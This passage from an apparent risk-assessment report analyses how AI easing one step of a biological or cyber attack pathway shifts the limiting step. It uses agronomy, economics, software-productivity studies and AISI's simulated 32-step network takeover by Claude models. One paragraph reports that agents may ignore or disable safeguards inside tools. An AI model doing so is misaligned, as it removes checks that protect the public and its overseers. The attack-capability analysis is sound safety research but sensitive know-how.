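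Human permission differs from the other limits because people can deliberately strengthen it in response to AI. They can also weaken it by automating the check. AutoDNA simulates the instructions for its instruments before running them, which can catch errors such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place. The simulation doesn't address whether anyone should be doing the experiment at all. Haibo Chen, one of the system's creators, says AutoDNA would need explicit steps for human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress.

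The Frontier Model Forum argues against relying on permission at a single point, because agents may be able to reproduce parts of restricted biological tools from public sources, and recent experiments suggest that they may ignore or disable safeguards inside an individual tool. The Forum suggests adding access restrictions, further authorisation, logging and human review for the riskier kinds of work. How much these would help depends on whether the reviewers understand what they are approving and have time to look at it. Turner wants the complete system tested to see whether its screening catches prohibited experiments.

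### Why "beyond AI's reach" needs a date

A claim that AI cannot help with a step applies to particular tools at a particular time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack. That agreed with the null result of RAND's planning exercise. By September 2025, Anthropic was reporting planning trials in which people with its newer Claude models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than people with the internet alone. Anthropic was testing its own models with the safeguards removed, and producing a better plan does not show that someone could build a weapon. Even so, the earlier finding could no longer be relied on for planning, the step it had measured.

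Laboratory trial results also go out of date quickly. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and participants started using them. The results appeared about six months after the last session. But a recent benchmark score cannot simply replace a new trial. Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants in the trial's AI group had access to o3, but 95% of them failed to complete the core sequence.

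A claim based on the trial should specify the tools as well as the date. The participants had general chat models and four hours of training in using them, but no agents running specialist biological software and no robots doing the bench work. So the trial supports the claim that, in the summer of 2025, novices with those models and an equipped laboratory rarely completed the core tasks within eight weeks. Extending that claim to the end of 2026 assumes that the model mistakes that misled many of those novices still matter, and the reanalysis suggests that newer models no longer make several of them.

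## What do Liebig's law and the theory of constraints say about relieving a constraint?

If AI makes a hard step easier, the actor still has to complete the rest of the pathway, and another step may become the main obstacle. Liebig's law, from agriculture, and the theory of constraints, from management, both imply that relieving a constraint helps only until another one takes over. The constraint might be a shortage in the soil or a slow machine in a factory. These ideas were developed for crops and factories, though, and attacks differ from both.

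### Liebig's law

The German agronomist Carl Sprengel argued that a plant will not grow if it lacks any substance it needs, and will grow poorly if any one is in short supply. The chemist Justus von Liebig made the idea famous in the 1840s. Under Liebig's law, the factor scarcest relative to need sets the size of the crop, and adding more of anything else has no effect.

Suppose a crop needs ten kilograms of nitrogen and one of phosphorus for every tonne it yields, and a field contains 50 kilograms of nitrogen and eight of phosphorus. The field yields only five tonnes because that is all the nitrogen can support, although the smaller amount of phosphorus is enough for eight. Adding phosphorus doesn't raise the yield. Adding nitrogen does, until the soil contains 80 kilograms and the yield reaches eight tonnes. Phosphorus then becomes the limit, and any further nitrogen is wasted. Textbooks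 often illustrate this with a barrel whose staves have different lengths. The barrel holds water only up to the top of the shortest stave, and lengthening that stave lets it hold more until the next shortest one becomes the limit.

The German agronomist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich argued in 1909 that yields level off gradually, rather than climbing in a straight line and then stopping. In his equation, each dose of a nutrient closes a fixed share of the gap between the present yield and the highest attainable one. If one dose closes half the gap, the next closes half of what remains. The mathematician Bernhard Baule later extended the equation to several nutrients by multiplying their effects. If a field has enough nitrogen for 80% of the maximum yield and enough phosphorus for 50%, Baule's version gives a yield of 40%, and adding either nutrient would raise it. Under Liebig's law, the same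 field would yield 50%, and adding nitrogen would not increase the yield.

The American zoologist Victor Shelford pointed out in the 1910s that too much of something can limit an organism, just as too little can. Adding a resource can therefore reduce growth, as when more rain falls on a waterlogged plant.

### Co-limitation

Co-limitation means that two or more factors restrict an outcome at the same time. Ecologists test for it by adding nitrogen, phosphorus or both to lakes, seas and land and measuring the extra plant or algal growth. Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, combined 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 terrestrial experiments. In all three environments, adding both nutrients produced more growth than adding either one alone. On average, nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone had similar effects,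 although nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. Many ecologists had thought that phosphorus was the main limit in lakes and nitrogen the main limit on land.

These averages are compatible with Liebig's law, because adding plenty of both nutrients to the field described above would also raise growth more than adding either one alone. An average can also combine sites that respond differently. When researchers fertilised 42 grassland sites on five continents, nitrogen alone raised growth by 18%, phosphorus alone by 9%, and the two together by 39%. Figures like these could arise because most sites responded to both nutrients, or because some responded first to nitrogen and others first to phosphorus.

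Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, therefore classified experiments one at a time. They used 641 experiments from the same collection in which researchers had tested nitrogen, phosphorus, both and neither. They distinguished these patterns:

| Pattern | One nutrient alone | The other alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial limitation (Liebig's case) | More growth | No response | Still more growth |
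| Simultaneous co-limitation | No response | No response | More growth |
| Independent co-limitation | More growth | More growth | More growth |

About 65% of the experiments showed some limitation by nitrogen or phosphorus. Co-limitation, either simultaneous or independent, appeared in 28% of all experiments and was more common than serial limitation. More than half of the experiments showed some kind of synergy between the nutrients, but this is weaker evidence against Liebig's law than the co-limitation result, because serial limitation can also produce synergy.

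By subtraction, 37% of the experiments showed either serial limitation or a response to just one nutrient. Both results are compatible with one limiting factor at a time, so Liebig's law fits a little over half of the experiments that found any limitation. Simultaneous co-limitation can also be a special case of the law. If two nutrients are equally scarce relative to need, adding only one has no effect because the other is still too scarce.

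The shares are imprecise because, as Harpole and colleagues found, they depend heavily on the threshold for counting a response. They counted one only if growth was at least 38.5% above that of the untreated plots. A lower threshold produced more cases of independent co-limitation, while a higher one produced more cases of simultaneous co-limitation or no response at all. Experiments can also miss a limiting nutrient if they don't test it. Costello, Akinnifesi and colleagues (2026), in *Anaemic Streams*, report that iron and other trace metals frequently limit growth in streams, which an experiment with only nitrogen and phosphorus could not detect.

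One reason for co-limitation is that Liebig's law originally described individual crop plants, whereas a meadow contains many species. If one species is short of nitrogen and its neighbour is short of phosphorus, the meadow responds to either nutrient even though each plant responds to only one. In *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, Fay found that nitrogen and phosphorus together limited growth in a grassland experiment, and suggested that different nutrients may limit different parts of a plant community. Plants can also adjust to a shortage of a nutrient such as phosphorus by devoting more of their resources to obtaining it, which brings the supplies of different nutrients closer to balance.

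Would-be attackers resemble the meadow in the first respect. Suppose that, of a hundred people, forty lack only a necessary skill, forty lack only the materials, and twenty lack both. Relieving either shortage alone lets forty people proceed, and relieving both lets all hundred proceed. Eighty of these people each have a single binding step, but the group responds to help with either. Attackers can also adjust by moving money and people from the steps they find easy to the one they find hard. A group that has done this may face several obstacles of similar difficulty, with no single step causing most of its failures.

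### The theory of constraints

Eliyahu Goldratt introduced the theory of constraints in his 1984 business novel *The Goal*. According to the theory, at any time, one or a few constraints limit how much an organisation can achieve. Goldratt measures a company's achievement mainly by throughput, the rate at which it makes money through sales.

Consider a bakery that can mix dough for 90 loaves an hour, bake 10 and pack 60. It sells 10 loaves an hour, and a faster mixer would only produce a pile of unbaked dough. Goldratt's method for improving such a system has five focusing steps:

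1. Identify the constraint, which here is the oven.
2. Exploit it by getting as much as possible from the existing oven, for example by keeping it running through the lunch break.
3. Subordinate everything else to it by mixing dough only as fast as the oven can take it, with a small stock ready so that the oven never stands empty.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity, such as a larger oven.
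5. If this breaks the constraint, return to the first step, and do not let inertia become the new constraint.

Suppose the owner buys an oven that can bake 90 loaves an hour. Sales rise from 10 to 60 loaves an hour and stop there, because packing is now the constraint. A third of the new oven's capacity goes unused until someone improves the packing. The warning about inertia applies to managers who keep organising the day around the oven. Safety analysts can make the same mistake if they keep testing whether AI helps with a step that no longer limits attackers.

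The next constraint may also be outside the production line. If customers want only 40 loaves an hour, the larger oven raises sales only to 40. A company rule can also be the next constraint, for example if it allows only one employee to load the oven and that person can load just 20 loaves an hour.

Relieving a constraint at one stage can do little for the whole process. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that took over cable soldering in a motor factory. Throughput at that stage rose by an estimated 81% to 99%, but the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%, because soldering had taken up only about a tenth of the total production time. The 5% estimate adds up the time each motor spends at every stage. If all the stages run at once on different motors, output depends on the slowest stage, and speeding up any other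 stage adds nothing.

Goldratt argues that a system must always have a constraint, because without one its throughput would be infinite. This argument does not apply to an attacker's chance of success, which cannot exceed one. An attacker could be nearly certain to complete every step, leaving no hard step. If there is a next constraint, it may be weak. After the owner replaced the oven, the bakery still had a constraint but sold six times as much bread.

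### Minimum and product

The bakery's output is the minimum of its three capacities, whereas the chain rule multiplies the chances of success at each step. The two calculations therefore give different predictions for what happens when a constraint is relieved. Suppose the three steps of a pathway have success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Change | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.054 |
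| Raise 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Raise 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Raise both | 0.9 | 0.729 |

If the minimum sets the result, relieving the hardest step multiplies it by six, and the 0.6 then prevents any further gain. If the product sets the result, the same change multiplies it by nine, because the 0.6 lowers the total without reducing the proportional gain.

Helping the middle step doesn't change the minimum until someone relieves the hardest step. It raises the product by half whether it comes before or after that relief, but the absolute gain depends on the order. Raising the middle step from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.027 to the product while the hardest step is at 0.1, but 0.243 once the hardest step has reached 0.9. Help that looked unimportant before the hardest step eased can therefore matter a great deal afterwards.

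Whether an attack behaves more like the minimum or the product depends partly on how attackers' abilities overlap. The product is right if the abilities are independent, and the minimum is right if everyone who can do a harder step can also do all the easier ones. Liebig's law would therefore describe a group of attackers exactly if their abilities overlapped in this second way both before and after AI helped them, which seems unlikely. The smallest factor is a ceiling in either case, but help with the other steps makes a difference unless the result equals that ceiling.

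### Elasticity of substitution

Economists have a single measure that covers both cases. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In the standard formula for three inputs, output is

Y = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + w₃x₃^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

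where the *x*'s are the inputs and the *w*'s are weights that add up to one.

When σ is below one, *r* is negative, so the smallest input contributes the largest term. At σ = 0.3, for example, *r* is about −2.33. Inputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 raised to that power give about 1.3, 3.3 and 215. With equal weights, the smallest input therefore accounts for 98% of the sum, and output is about 0.16. Increasing the middle input from 0.6 to 0.9 raises output by less than half a per cent, while increasing the smallest from 0.1 to 0.9 raises it nearly fivefold. As σ approaches zero, the largest term dominates the sum and output approaches the value of the smallest input.

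As σ approaches one, output approaches the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight. With three equal weights, this is the cube root of the ordinary product, so increasing one input from 0.6 to 0.9 raises output by about 14% rather than 50%. Economists usually choose weights that add up to one so that doubling every input doubles output. Probabilities in a chain don't follow this rule, since doubling the chance of success at each of three steps multiplies the overall chance by eight.

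Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula to estimate how AI could affect economic growth. They treat an economy as a large set of essential tasks and set σ at 0.3. Output then stays finite even if machines perform nearly all the tasks infinitely well, because the remaining tasks limit it. They support a low σ partly with studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other. One meta-analysis found an average elasticity of 0.3, while more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity should be lower between tasks than between capital and labour.

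They also cite the share of US business income that pays for computers, which fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3% recently, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if cheap computing cannot replace the other things a business needs, because its price would then fall faster than its use grows. But these figures describe whole economies, so they don't show how easily an attacker could make up for a missing skill with better planning.

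In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, weak links delay the benefits of automation for a long time but don't necessarily prevent them. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a draft with preliminary figures, and its measure of past automation comes from queries to ChatGPT's research tool.

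The long delay followed by rapid change would matter for harm as well. Suppose AI has raised every step of a pathway except one to nearly 100%, and the remaining step still succeeds one time in a thousand. The overall chance of success is still below one in a thousand, and may have changed little over several years of AI progress. If AI then raises the remaining step to 50%, the overall chance rises to nearly 50%. The earlier progress made this jump possible, so a long period with no visible increase in risk would be poor evidence that the next improvement will also have little effect.

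Economists and AI researchers disagree about how strongly weak links will limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts his argument. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) does not. It expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the wider disagreement is largely about whether weak links are a serious constraint. Whether they seriously constrain attacks is also an open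 question, and the answer could differ between pathways.

### O-ring production

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that this O-ring model is named after the faulty seal involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, in which the failure of one cheap part destroyed a sophisticated machine.

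Because the chances of success at each step multiply, improving one step helps most where the other steps already work well. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who concludes that making some steps of a work process more reliable, cheaper or faster increases the value of the remaining human ones. This implies that the same help can have very different effects for different attackers. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at one step from 0.5 to 1. A group with a 0.9 chance at each of two other steps gains about forty percentage points in its overall chance of success, while a group with a 0.1 chance at each gains half a percentage point. Both groups' chances double, but almost all the added danger comes from the more capable group.

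*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls this the focus mechanism and gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

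Through the focus mechanism, help with the easy steps can raise the chance of completing the hard one by freeing up time for it. Suppose an amateur has twelve weekends to restore an antique clock. Finding parts and cleaning the case take nine of them, which leaves three for a repair that has a 5% chance of success each weekend. The chance of completing the repair is about 14%. If an assistant who knows nothing about repairing clocks does all the other work, the amateur can spend all twelve weekends on the repair, and the chance rises to about 46%, even though the chance of success each weekend is still 5%.

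The focus mechanism works only when extra time or attention helps with the hard step. It would not have helped the photographer, because watching the sky longer does not remove the clouds. An attacker who needs a guarded material may also gain little from extra time if the guards are effective. There may still be an indirect effect, because a group that lacks only a material or an expert has more reason to spend heavily on bribery or recruitment than one that would fail anyway.

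### Several constraints at once

The bakery's owner relieved one constraint at a time, but a general-purpose AI system may improve many steps together. Suppose three steps have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and AI halves the failure rate at each. The probabilities become 0.95, 0.8 and 0.55, and their product rises from 0.054 to 0.418. If AI had halved the failure rate only at the hardest step, the product would have risen to 0.297. The gain is larger when AI improves every step because it also weakens the next constraint.

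Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why steps might switch to AI in groups. They model a firm whose work is a sequence of necessary steps. A person must check the output of an AI step that stands alone, but a run of consecutive AI steps, which they call a chain, needs only one check at the end. It can therefore be cheaper to give AI the whole run, even if a person would do one of the steps better.

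In a simplified example, a task has three consecutive steps, and a person takes thirty minutes to do the middle one by hand. The AI's work takes no time, but each check of it takes ten minutes, and the person has the AI redo any work that fails. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at each outer step but only 25% of the time at the middle one. Using the AI for the middle step alone would take four checks on average, or forty minutes, so the person is faster by hand.

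If the person does the middle step and uses AI for the other two, the total is about 52 minutes: about 11 minutes for each AI step and 30 minutes of manual work. If AI does all three in one run, the run succeeds about 20% of the time, so the person needs about five checks, or 49 minutes. Handing over the middle step saves time even though AI is worse at it. If AI's success rate on the middle step were 20%, the single run would take about 62 minutes, so the person would keep doing that step by hand. A small improvement in AI can therefore change how the firm does the whole sequence.

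Demirer and colleagues find some support for their model in data on how people use AI at work. AI does consecutive steps more often than it would by chance, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Neighbouring steps may share other features that suit them to AI, so this pattern does not prove that chaining is the cause. They also find that workplaces use AI for fewer of the steps it could do when those steps are scattered through the process, even if they make up the same share of all steps.

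That last finding suggests that cyberattacks and biological attacks differ. Many steps of a cyberattack take place on computers, so an AI system could do several in a row if it became reliable enough. In a biological pathway, physical work interrupts the steps that AI could do by itself, which should make long chains of such steps harder to form. The example also assumes that the attacker loses little when a run fails and that someone can recognise the failure. These assumptions don't hold for an attack that alerts its target or uses up scarce material.

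### From steady output to one success

A bakery and a farm need regular output, but a person who wants to cause a catastrophe may need to succeed only once. Baking 10 loaves an hour in the original oven is a serious limit for a business, but anyone prepared to wait ten hours can have 100 loaves. Similarly, a stage that makes commercial production slow or expensive may not stop an attacker who wants a single batch, unless the wait exceeds their patience or gives somebody time to notice. A process that fails ninety-nine times in a hundred would ruin most manufacturers, but an attacker who can make a hundred attempts might accept it.

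This difference can also make a hard step more protective than Liebig's law implies. A field with half the nitrogen it needs still yields half a crop, but an attacker who completes half the steps usually causes none of the intended harm. When a harm is all-or-nothing, relieving the constraint by less than the attacker needs may have no effect.

An attacker can also choose between routes, while a bakery has to use the equipment it owns. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for choice within each task, because either people or machines can do it, whichever is cheaper. They treat an invention as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and with a tractor. This resembles a pathway in which every step is necessary but some can be done in several ways. A task may therefore remain a weak link only until someone finds a new procedure for it.

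Comparing entire routes by their hardest steps can be misleading. Suppose one route has success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and another has 0.3 at each of three steps. If the steps are independent, the second route's chance of success is 0.027, half the first route's 0.054, yet a comparison of only the hardest steps would make the second route look three times as dangerous. Relieving a single step would also help the first route far more. Raising its hardest step to 0.9 would increase its chance of success to 0.486, while raising any one step of the second route to 0.9 would increase that route's chance to only 0.081.

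Jones also thinks weak links will slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. An economy may need to automate nearly all its tasks before AI brings very large gains, but damaging one link of a chain can do great harm. He gives the examples of a hacker using a powerful AI system to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Here the chain is the system that people depend on, and the attacker wants it to fail.

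Breaking any particular part may still take several steps, one of which may be hard, but each part gives the attacker another route to try. The amount of harm depends on whether the system has a spare for the broken part and how long people can manage without it.

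## When AI relieves one step, does the next one hold?

The theory of constraints implies that once AI has relieved one step, a later step will limit the gain. It does not predict how much that step will limit the gain, or for how long. Some of the best measurements come from software development, because AI has made one early step, writing code, much faster, and programmers' tools record many of the later steps.

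### From writing code to releasing software

Programmers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. They group commits into pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the project, and from time to time they publish the result as a numbered release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, to see how far AI's help carries through to releases. (Demirer also co-wrote the model of task chains described earlier.)

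The researchers studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task and return a finished pull request. Because the tools weren't assigned at random, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same week one year earlier. They compared each pair 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when initial experimentation had ended. Adopters might have been entering a busy period, so the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

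Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180% and releases by 30%. This contrast overstates the loss a little, because autonomous agents can't publish releases and so contribute nothing to the 30%. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The gains for the other two generations shrink towards the end of the process:

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
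| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

No single later step accounts for the drop. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work of reviewing changes, fitting them together and preparing releases, but they infer this from the shrinking percentages and did not measure how people spent their time. Part of the drop may come from how output is measured. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the line count. A release can also contain more improvements than before, so 30% more releases might mean more than 30% more finished work.

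The researchers also fitted the elasticity formula from economics to the autocomplete results and got 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for whole economies. With that value, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must also have helped with some of the later steps. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the intermediate steps, and think the bottleneck is moving to later steps as AI improves.

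The next limit can also lie outside production, as it did for the bakery with too few customers. Apple's app store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, either there or in Google's stores for Android apps and browser extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time to find and try them; the data fit both explanations. The results cover only about a year since agents became common, so use may still catch up.

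### A review step that gave way

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to reviewers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

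Developers started using AI in different months. The researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

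Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company. The main estimate of AI's contribution is an increase of about 46%, but two alternative methods give smaller effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools, so other companies would probably see a smaller increase.

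A doubling at one firm is not directly comparable to the 30% on GitHub, because the firm counted pull requests. On GitHub, pull requests rose by about 150% with all three generations of tools combined. He and colleagues did not measure releases at the firm.

Review was the obvious next constraint. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If every change had still required careful human review, merging would have slowed to the reviewers' pace. Instead, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Review still caused some delay, since pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review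 to merging. But He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did.

It is unclear how much protection the company lost. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and AI reviewers may catch many faults. But a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, and He and colleagues say that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company's chosen measure of success, merged pull requests, could not have revealed a loss of protection either, because it counts a change the same way whether reviewers study it or approve it without scrutiny.

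### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out a long cyberattack by themselves. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to explore and take over a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones and require several kinds of work, including reconnaissance, credential theft and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to find out how it works).

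According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the simulation's 32 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Whatever kept Opus 4.6 from finishing therefore held back the best models for about two months.

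The averages also suggest that a few obstacles near the middle may have been much harder than most of the later steps. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts, and three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, which is little further than Opus 4.6 got. So the typical failed run ended not far past halfway, while three runs completed all the remaining steps. Ten runs are too few to be sure, and an average doesn't show where each run ended.

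A second simulation shows how easy it is to misjudge a later step when a model gets stuck on an earlier one. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and the first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its failure was poor evidence that the industrial part was a barrier for AI. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The industrial steps may have stopped some of the other seven attempts, but they did not reliably stop the model.

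These results apply to small networks without defenders. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, left out the monitoring tools and security staff that many real companies have, and did not penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the simulation as a proxy for a model's ability to carry out long attacks rather than a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The simulation did not test getting in or staying unnoticed, so both could still be hard steps. However, the models were still progressing when they reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced more complete runs.

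### Why some steps ease together

After AI made an early step easier, the next step was still a limit in the app stores for at least the first year. At the software company, it stopped being a limit within months because managers and engineers changed how they worked. In AISI's simulation, a single new model got through a series of steps at once.

Steps are likely to become easier together when they depend on the same skill. Someone who moves to France without speaking French will struggle to rent a flat, open a bank account, see a doctor and find a job. A year of French lessons will make all four easier. An analyst who lists them as separate obstacles might miss this and expect each to become the main one when the last is solved. The lessons won't do much about her work permit, which depends on an official's decision, or about the number of flats in the city.

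The steps of a network attack resemble the four obstacles that French lessons relieve. They all involve reading technical output, writing code, keeping to a plan and noticing mistakes, so a model that improves at these things improves at every step. AISI's tests of isolated skills also suggest this. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Even if Anthropic trained each skill separately, an attacker would still get all the improvements in one release.

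The timing of programmers' gains also fits this explanation. Demirer and colleagues studied only people who started using the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks. The gain in their commits was steady for months, then rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, became available. He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers became more experienced with AI, but they could not separate the effect of experience from that of better models. If better models are the main cause, many users will find several steps easier at about the same time. If experience matters more, the change will be gradual and come first to the heaviest users.

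Small improvements at many steps can have a large combined effect. Suppose all 32 steps of an attack are equally hard and independent. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time then succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time. If its failure rate at every step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%, it will complete the attack 60% of the time. Making one step certain to succeed would raise the completion rate only to 31%.

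If the pathway also has a step that needs a guarded material, and the attacker succeeds at that step 1% of the time, the same general improvement raises the chance of completing the whole pathway from 0.3% to 0.6%. The risk still doubles, but it can't exceed 1% unless the attacker gets better at the guarded step, and greater skill with computers may not help much with that.

Biological pathways probably contain both kinds of step. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the AI group did better at nearly every intermediate step but not at the whole sequence. One would expect this result if the advice helped at every step but was not yet good enough to get people through all of them. Better advice might therefore make much of the laboratory work easier at once, but it would do less to help anyone obtain controlled materials.

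Limits that depend on institutions are harder to predict because their strength depends on what the people in charge want and how much work they have, as well as on what AI can do. The software company weakened its human review because it wanted more output and the reviewers had too much to do. A company that screens orders for dangerous materials has more reason to keep checking, but it could face the same pressure if AI multiplied the number of requests. Institutions can also tighten their checks, and AISI notes that the AI capabilities that help attackers can help defenders too.

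### Relying on the next step

Suppose a developer based its claim of low risk on one hard step, then learns that its new model has relieved that step. The developer now proposes to rely on the next hard step in the pathway.

If the next step holds, it becomes the new limit on the risk, but the risk is still higher than before because more attempts reach that step. The best evidence that it holds is a record of many attempts that reached it and failed. The app stores provide this kind of evidence, since far more apps appeared but total use stayed flat. A record in which almost nobody reached the step does not provide it.

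A step that is likely to fail later gives the developer time to prepare another protection. At the software company, that time was a matter of months. The developer would also need a way to detect when the step is weakening. If the step is a human check, the developer could insert cases with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. The software company would have learned more from this than from its count of merged changes.

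If both steps depend on the same skill, the second may add almost no protection, because a model good enough for the first will often be good enough for the second. Counting the steps that remain can therefore overstate the protection against a better model. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of an attack's 32 steps, and the next model completed all 32 in three runs out of ten.

Before a model can do the first hard step, testers can check whether the later steps would still limit the risk. They can give the model the results of the earlier steps and test it on the later ones. If it already does those well, the step it can't yet do is the only one limiting the risk.

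Often nobody will know whether the two steps depend on the same skill, and the estimate should account for that uncertainty. Suppose the next step used to have a 5% success rate, and there is a 40% chance that whatever relieved the first step also raised that rate to 80%. The expected success rate is then 35% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80%), seven times what the developer would estimate by assuming the next step hadn't changed.

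## When must the whole pathway be assessed as well as the hard step?

A developer who doesn't know how the steps of a pathway depend on one another can still test the hard step by itself. If the test puts a low enough ceiling on the risk, the other steps don't need to be assessed. Otherwise, someone has to assess the whole pathway. They can estimate every step and combine the estimates, or run an end-to-end test, in which a person or model attempts all or a long stretch of the pathway.

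### The case for each approach

A single step is often easy to test. The laboratory trial that Righetti proposes would take three months, whereas nobody could ethically test the last stage of the same pathway, in which a virus spreads among people. Testing one step also reveals less information that an attacker could use. When Righetti estimated how likely a released virus would be to cause an epidemic, he left out much of his reasoning because it was sensitive, and offered to share more with some decision-makers. Most readers therefore can't check that estimate the way they could check a trial's results.

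Assessing the whole pathway can reveal things that a one-step test misses, such as help that adds up across several steps, a route around the hard step, or a rise in the number of people who try. It can also show how much AI has raised the risk, which a ceiling alone cannot. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al.) calls for whole-chain analysis even though it found little added risk from the language models of its time, so the demand for such analysis does not come only from people who think the danger is great.

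Estimating a whole pathway doesn't have to cost much. Righetti paid eleven reviewers a total of $8,000 to work through his model and supply their own figures. However, nobody can check many of their estimates. An end-to-end test would provide measurements, but Anterola and colleagues could find a suitable one only for cyberattacks. They report that no single biological evaluation covers the full chain, has been validated across companies, and still leaves room for better models to score higher.

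### Righetti's model of lone-actor epidemics

Righetti's model starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money to buy the equipment. It multiplies this by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, the chance that such a person tries in a given year, and the chance that the attack becomes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The product is the annual chance of such an epidemic, and multiplying it by the sixth quantity, deaths per epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year.

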